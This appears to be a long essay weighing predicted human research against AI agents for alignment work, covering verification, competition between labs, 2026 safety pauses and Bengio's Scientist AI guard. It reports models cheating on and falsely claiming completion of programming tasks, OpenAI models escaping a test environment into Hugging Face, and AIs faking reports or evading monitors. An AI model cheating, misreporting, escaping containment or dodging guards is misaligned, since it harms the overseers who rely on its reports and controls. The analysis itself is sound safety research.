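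Alignment research ranges from easy to hard to verify. Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' methods than inventing them would have taken. Checking was not the main bottleneck in that project, though it was difficult to design a score that the agents couldn't cheat. They expect agents' ideas to become harder to verify if the agents learn only to maximise scores.

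The most important question, whether a new AI is safe to use, has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong answer to it even if none of them tries to sabotage the work. Nobody can test the AI's safety directly without risk, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and can misjudge how much it proves.

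Models already misreport their work when tasks are too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which, on impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing 29% of the time. People can catch most of these cases today, but they may not catch equally misleading arguments about safety.

### Would predicted human research be easier to check?

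Errors might be easier to find in predicted human research than in agents' research. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be hard to find, partly because training rewards work that looks right to human judges, so the errors that remain are the ones those judges tend to miss. A model that only predicts text has had no such training. Agents may also make mistakes unlike any that people make, and may justify their conclusions with arguments that nobody can follow. A good prediction of a human researcher's work would contain human mistakes, which reviewers have experience in finding, and arguments that at least the researcher being predicted could understand.

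Some of the advantage disappears if the prediction is imperfect. A predicted experiment has no data for readers to check. If developers use reinforcement learning to make the predicted papers more convincing, they bring back the pressure to please human judges. Deliberate errors by a hidden malign AI would be worse still. But an agent might also sabotage research on purpose, a possibility that Bowkis and colleagues set aside.

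Prediction doesn't solve the problem of shared errors either. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new AI is safe, and each has a 30% chance of missing a serious danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, and that assumption hides the danger, the chance that they all miss it is at least 10%. Agents running on one model are likely to share assumptions, and so are researchers predicted by one model. Because the predicted researchers may have different names and writing styles, a reader could easily mistake them for independent experts.

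Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to be pressured to approve large amounts of AI-written work quickly, and to struggle to see how errors in one paper affect the others. A predictor that costs $800 per researcher-year could overwhelm its readers just as easily as a team of agents could. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI condense a large body of research into a few new papers, and scoring these by how well another AI can use them to predict the original conclusions. Users of a predictor could do the same, or request only a few papers to begin with.

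If predicted research is easier to check, it could be faster overall even when agents produce better work per token. The AES attack took about 37 days, one week to find and a month to check. If a predicted team had found the same attack in a week and people could have checked it in half the time, the total would have been about 22 days. Nobody has measured whether people find errors more easily in predicted human research. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that could be adapted to test this. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would try to catch them with AI help.

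## Would developers accept the loss?

Even if errors in predicted research are easier to find, the method helps only if developers use it. A company with a good pre-trained model would have to give up the agents it could build from that model, and it might gain little if its rivals used their own predictors carelessly.

### Rivals can copy the model and skip the care

Hubinger and colleagues expect predictive models to spread fairly easily. Once the leading company has shown that one way of training produces transformative AI, a company that is behind has little reason to spend heavily on an untested alternative. The same argument doesn't apply to prompts, because trying another conditional takes minutes rather than the months needed to train a leading model. A rival could build the same kind of model, ask it for a complete solution to alignment dated 2060, and act on an answer that a hidden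 malign AI might have written.

Carelessness inside the leading company could be just as harmful. In one of the paper's examples, an employee asks the model about their future great-grandchildren out of curiosity. In another, someone checks what share prices will be when they plan to retire. Both questions are about a distant future that may well contain powerful AI. The company would have to filter out dangerous prompts and keep its staff disciplined for as long as it had the model.

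Other researchers may want predicted papers on making AI more capable. A developer could also do without the papers and train a system to take actions that lead to predicted futures a predicted human approves of. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect powerful predictors to bring dangerous AI closer and leave very little time to use a predicted solution to alignment.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Suppose a careful company has a three-month lead. At the speeds estimated earlier, its model would take about 12 days to write out five years of work by 20 researchers. If people then spent a month checking the results, they would have about seven weeks to use them before a rival had an equally good model. In that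 time they would have to achieve something that also protects people from the rival's model, such as finding an alignment method cheap enough for everyone to adopt. Hubinger and colleagues consider this one of the largest difficulties with the approach.

Acting on predictions can also make later predictions riskier. If a company keeps taking surprising actions on a model's advice, newer models may assign a higher probability to a manipulative AI being behind them. Hubinger and colleagues recommend taking a few actions with broad effects rather than many narrow ones. A careful company can follow this advice, but it can't stop its rivals from taking surprising actions.

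### Why tools tend to become agents

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps to illustrate the idea of keeping AI as a tool. The software works out a route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing that competition would push developers from tools to agents.

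Having a person approve every step is slow and expensive, so a company can save money by letting the software act by itself. In fast markets such as share trading, a company that waits for human approval may lose every trade.

Second, agents should also be better at learning and thinking, because both involve choosing which data to collect, which calculation to run next and when to stop. Suppose a behaviour starts to appear in an AI model at some point on a scale of 1,000 settings, and a researcher wants to find that point. A system that chooses its own tests can halve the remaining range each time and find the point in about 10 tests. A system that learns from randomly chosen tests needs about 667 on average, because those tests must include the settings immediately on either side of the point.

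Predicted researchers can also choose which tests to run, but they only get predicted results. Choosing the tests well doesn't help if the model doesn't already have the information about where the behaviour appears.

Eric Drexler gave a different reply in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), arguing that companies can automate even AI development with many separate services, each with a limited task and limited time and computation. On this view, much of the benefit of automation doesn't require an agent with broad, long-term goals. This weakens the case for all-purpose agents, but it doesn't strengthen the case for a system that can only write text, because many of Drexler's services would run experiments and act on the results.

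For several years after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, Branwen's second reason looked doubtful because the most impressive AI systems were text predictors. The later gains from reinforcement learning fit the argument much better, and so does the revenue from agents. When Anthropic raised funds in February 2026, it reported annualised revenue of $14 billion, including more than $2.5 billion from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Claude Code's revenue had more than doubled since the start of the year.

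Branwen's argument is about what competition rewards, but other things also influence developers. A developer loses money and trust if its agent breaks into another company's computers. Governments can also require human approval, as they often do in medicine, so that no company loses business by waiting for it. But if a company has to decide alone, Branwen's argument is a good reason to expect it to choose agents.

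### A product that claims to be human

Disclosure rules make it even harder to sell an assistant that claims to be human. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people interacting with them are told they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A California law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

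Even if a company displayed a notice next to the conversation, a model that kept contradicting it would be an unattractive product and might still cause legal trouble. Staff who used a predictor only for internal research would still have to be careful about sharing the results, because a prompt may include endorsements from real researchers. Those researchers could reasonably object if a paper they had never seen circulated under their names.

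Security is another reason not to sell open access to a strong predictor. Hubinger and colleagues point out that somebody could ask it for weapon designs from a world in which a war had prevented advanced AI. A company that limited access to prevent this would give up revenue that a rival selling a well-guarded assistant could earn.

### What developers have given up so far

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then halted work by its strongest models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused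 any development over safety, and that its own rules required a pause once a model posed a "critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had found early evidence that its Astra model might pose such a risk.

A second pause followed in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI has since kept its most advanced training offline and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Anthropic announced its own measures at the end of November. The table lists the main losses the two companies accepted.

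| Company | Measure | Length or size |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 |
| OpenAI | Monitors models that use tools | About 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models |
| Anthropic | Delayed pre-training of its next generation of models | At least 6 weeks |
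| Anthropic | Won't use a new frontier model in research to improve later models | First 14 days |

Developers have already made real sacrifices for security and safety. OpenAI wrote in August that securing its research had caused "great cost and delays", and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. With a fixed number of chips, monitoring that adds 20% to the computation reduces the amount of monitored work by about 17%. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

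Staff pressure may explain some of this. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several senior safety staff who had recently left OpenAI and quotes Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, who thought more researchers would have left without a pause. Amodei describes similar pressure from recruits. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become more interested in the practice.

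But the companies kept building agents while using these measures to contain, watch or delay them. A company that used its models only for prediction would, in effect, have to extend OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning indefinitely. By the rough estimate given earlier, better pre-training alone would take about five months to match what o3 gained from later training and reasoning. That is more than three times Anthropic's six-week delay, and a company could lose its whole lead in that time. It would also fall further behind each time its rivals improved their agents.

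The pauses didn't keep the models from users for long, either. Epoch AI was already testing GPT-6 Astra in October and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The day before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models' abilities.

Companies have also weakened promises that might have put them at a greater disadvantage. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models became too capable for it to control. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, arguing that pausing while others went ahead could make the world less safe. The same objection applies to a company that gives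 up agents while its rivals keep using them.

Even the newer measures are smaller than their supporters would like. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model can help improve its successors, but Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure to keep up in the race and satisfy investors. Anthropic had gone public on November 19, less than two weeks earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

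### Slowing down together

A company that acts alone bears the full loss from being careful but removes only part of the danger. Suppose five companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, so the chance of at least one disaster is 41%. If one company switches to a safer method that lowers its own chance to 2%, the overall chance falls to 36%. If all five switch, it falls to less than 10%. Each company might therefore be willing to give up its agents as part of an agreement but refuse to do so alone.

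AI developers now describe their situation in similar terms. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly doubt they can safely slow the race by themselves. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement doesn't call for a pause.

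*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a plan with three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that others could check whether the companies keep their promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has committed to the first step.

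In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a possible US law. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve AI, and create a broader system for pacing development. Amodei still thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The effect of a speed limit depends on how fast new models would arrive without it. If AI-led research would otherwise produce a new generation every 90 days, a 14-day wait that completely stopped work on the next one would lengthen the cycle by about 16%. A wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 67% to 100%. The real effect would be smaller, because older models could continue the research during the wait.

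Such a rule could leave a little time for predicted research, but it favours safety research in general without favouring prediction. It restricts using new models to improve later ones, and might leave a company free to use them for safety research. Five years of predicted work would take an estimated 12 days, which would just fit into Anthropic's 14-day wait. But a company could also have agents work on alignment during those two weeks.

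Agreements would help prediction more directly if they banned agents from doing AI research, because companies would then lose a much more useful alternative to predictors. Amodei's speed limit is much weaker than such a ban. It would also be hard to make sure that rivals use predictors carefully. A dangerous query can look like any other request, so it would be harder to detect than a large training run, which occupies a data centre for weeks or months. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee agents and how companies divide their computing power. None of these measurements would reveal a carelessly worded prompt, although embedded evaluators could in principle read the logs.

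Amodei's reason for slowing down now is also a reason against predicting an AI-free world. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones, and compares the attempt to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In Amodei's view, today's models provide plenty of useful evidence. If that is right, the main benefit of extra time is that researchers can study real, advanced AI, which they couldn't do in an AI-free world.

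People who think alignment is further away should expect less from a short delay than Amodei, who believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the earlier example, where alignment takes an average of 13 years and advanced AI arrives at the start of 2030, two more years would raise the chance of finishing in time from about 2% to 5%. A company might therefore want a source of research much faster than human work, even if everybody agreed to slow down.

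### Using prediction alongside agents

A developer could get some benefit from a predictor without giving up agents. It could keep selling agents and use a copy of the pre-trained model for its own safety research. It would already have the model, and at the prices given earlier, a year of a researcher's written thought might cost $800. Most of the expense would be staff time for writing careful prompts and checking the results, and a strong safety team might accept that just to get a second source of ideas. The company's agents would be as risky as before unless it used the research to make them safer.

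OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in suggests that such a copy would be most useful when agents are suspended. The initial halt applied to models that could run code or use tools with a route to the internet, and some research had to wait while engineers made the systems more secure. A predictor that only writes text needs neither tools nor code execution, so it could have kept working. Much of the new monitoring also applies only when models use tools, so a predictor might avoid part of the 20% overhead. This may be its clearest practical advantage over agents. But OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first, so safety researchers probably wouldn't have been without agents for long. OpenAI's new controls also do little to reduce simulation risk.

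Hubinger and colleagues suggest an even more modest use. A model could predict what one real researcher would do when well rested and in a good mood, and so help with tasks such as brainstorming, designing experiments and criticising arguments. They think a researcher's best and worst days differ greatly, so a model that predicted a long series of best days could be much more productive than the researcher it imitates.

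The prompt for a single good day doesn't have to include an earthquake or a collapse of the AI industry. If one working day in 20 is this good, a normal year contains about a dozen, so the prompt describes something that almost certainly happens. A hundred such days in a row would be extremely unlikely, but users could predict a hundred separate days instead. The researcher would then start each day without the previous day's ideas, which is acceptable for brainstorming but not for developing a long theory. Users could copy notes from one day to the next, though too much sudden progress in the notes would bring back the problem with chained predictions.

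The method would probably lose less ability this way, since it doesn't have to extrapolate through years of imagined history, but it would also offer less. A company can already ask an ordinary assistant to criticise an argument, and giving GPT-5 an author's earlier papers hardly improved its predictions of that author's next one. The extra trouble would be justified only if the predicted researcher noticed something that the assistant missed.

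Predictions could also serve as warnings. Before releasing an agent, a company could get a prediction of the news reports a year later. Hubinger and colleagues wouldn't trust a prediction that everything looks fine, because an AI that had taken control might have faked the reports. But they think people could probably trust a prediction of disaster. Such a warning might stop a company from releasing a moderately superhuman AI that couldn't hide the damage it caused. To act on it, the company would only have to delay one release, and developers have already accepted such delays in 2026.

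### A predictor that checks agents

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, made the best-known proposal for a predictor that checks agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a *Scientist AI*, a system that explains observations and has no goals of its own. One part would generate theories about the world, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Like Bengio's later design for an honest predictor, it would estimate how likely a statement is to be true, so it wouldn't need an imagined world in which humans do the research.

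Bengio and colleagues suggest using it to speed up science, including safety research, and as a guard for agents. Whenever an agent proposed an action, the guard would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if

P(harm | action, situation) > limit

This depends on how the guard treats theories that are unlikely but alarming. Suppose it assigns a 99% probability to a theory that puts the action's chance of causing harm at 0.1%, and a 1% probability to one that puts it at 90%. The average probability of harm is about 1%, so a guard with a 5% limit would allow the action. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more cautious rule that searches for plausible but worrying theories. A guard that acted on the second theory would block the action, but it would also block more harmless actions, so the agent would get less done.

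False alarms could account for much of the loss. Suppose an agent takes a million actions and one in 10,000 is harmful. A guard that catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones would stop 99 of the 100 harmful actions, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. Someone would have to review the blocked actions, or the agent would have to find another way to do the work. The one harmful action that got through might also be the worst, especially if the agent had learned what the guard tends to miss.

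Running the guard need not be expensive. At Fable 5.2's prices, reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one. If the guard were the same size as the agent, read each of the agent's tokens once and gave very short answers, it would add about 20% to the cost of the agent's writing, similar to the monitoring overhead OpenAI reports. If the guard also had to write as much reasoning as the agent, the extra cost would be 120%. OpenAI keeps costs down by using cheap detectors first and sending only suspicious cases to more powerful systems, and a Scientist AI could do the same.

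LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in June 2025, is developing the idea. It started with about $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. By comparison, OpenAI's agents could have used up to almost $13 million of computing on Navier–Stokes. LawZero planned to demonstrate its methods on open models first, then persuade companies or governments to pay for larger versions.

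LawZero may therefore still depend on the developers whose agents it wants to guard. Bengio told *The Guardian* at the launch that a guard must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. Training such a system from scratch would take a budget like a leading AI company's. Adapting a company's pre-trained model would require that company's cooperation, and LawZero would have to deal with whatever the model had already learned. The 2026 design for an honest predictor also had no finished algorithm, so LawZero still had basic technical work to do.

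Branwen's argument is also a problem for the Scientist AI. Finding out which theory is true often requires choosing an experiment, and a system that learned to choose experiments for their results would be closer to an agent. If people choose the experiments instead, they slow the system down. A user could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would achieve a goal and carrying out the answer, so its developer would have to control access.

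As a guard, however, the Scientist AI only has to spot danger well enough that a company prefers a guarded agent to an unguarded one. It doesn't have to outperform agents, and companies already pay for monitors with the same purpose. A guard is therefore much easier to adopt than a rule that replaces agents with predicted humans.

A guard would help least with the problem that predicted human research was supposed to solve. It may detect an attempt to break into a server, because people can describe that harm in advance and check many examples. But if an agent writes a paper arguing that a new AI is safe, the guard has to detect any serious mistake in the argument. Its developers have few reliable examples to test this on, since they don't know which of the most difficult safety arguments are correct.
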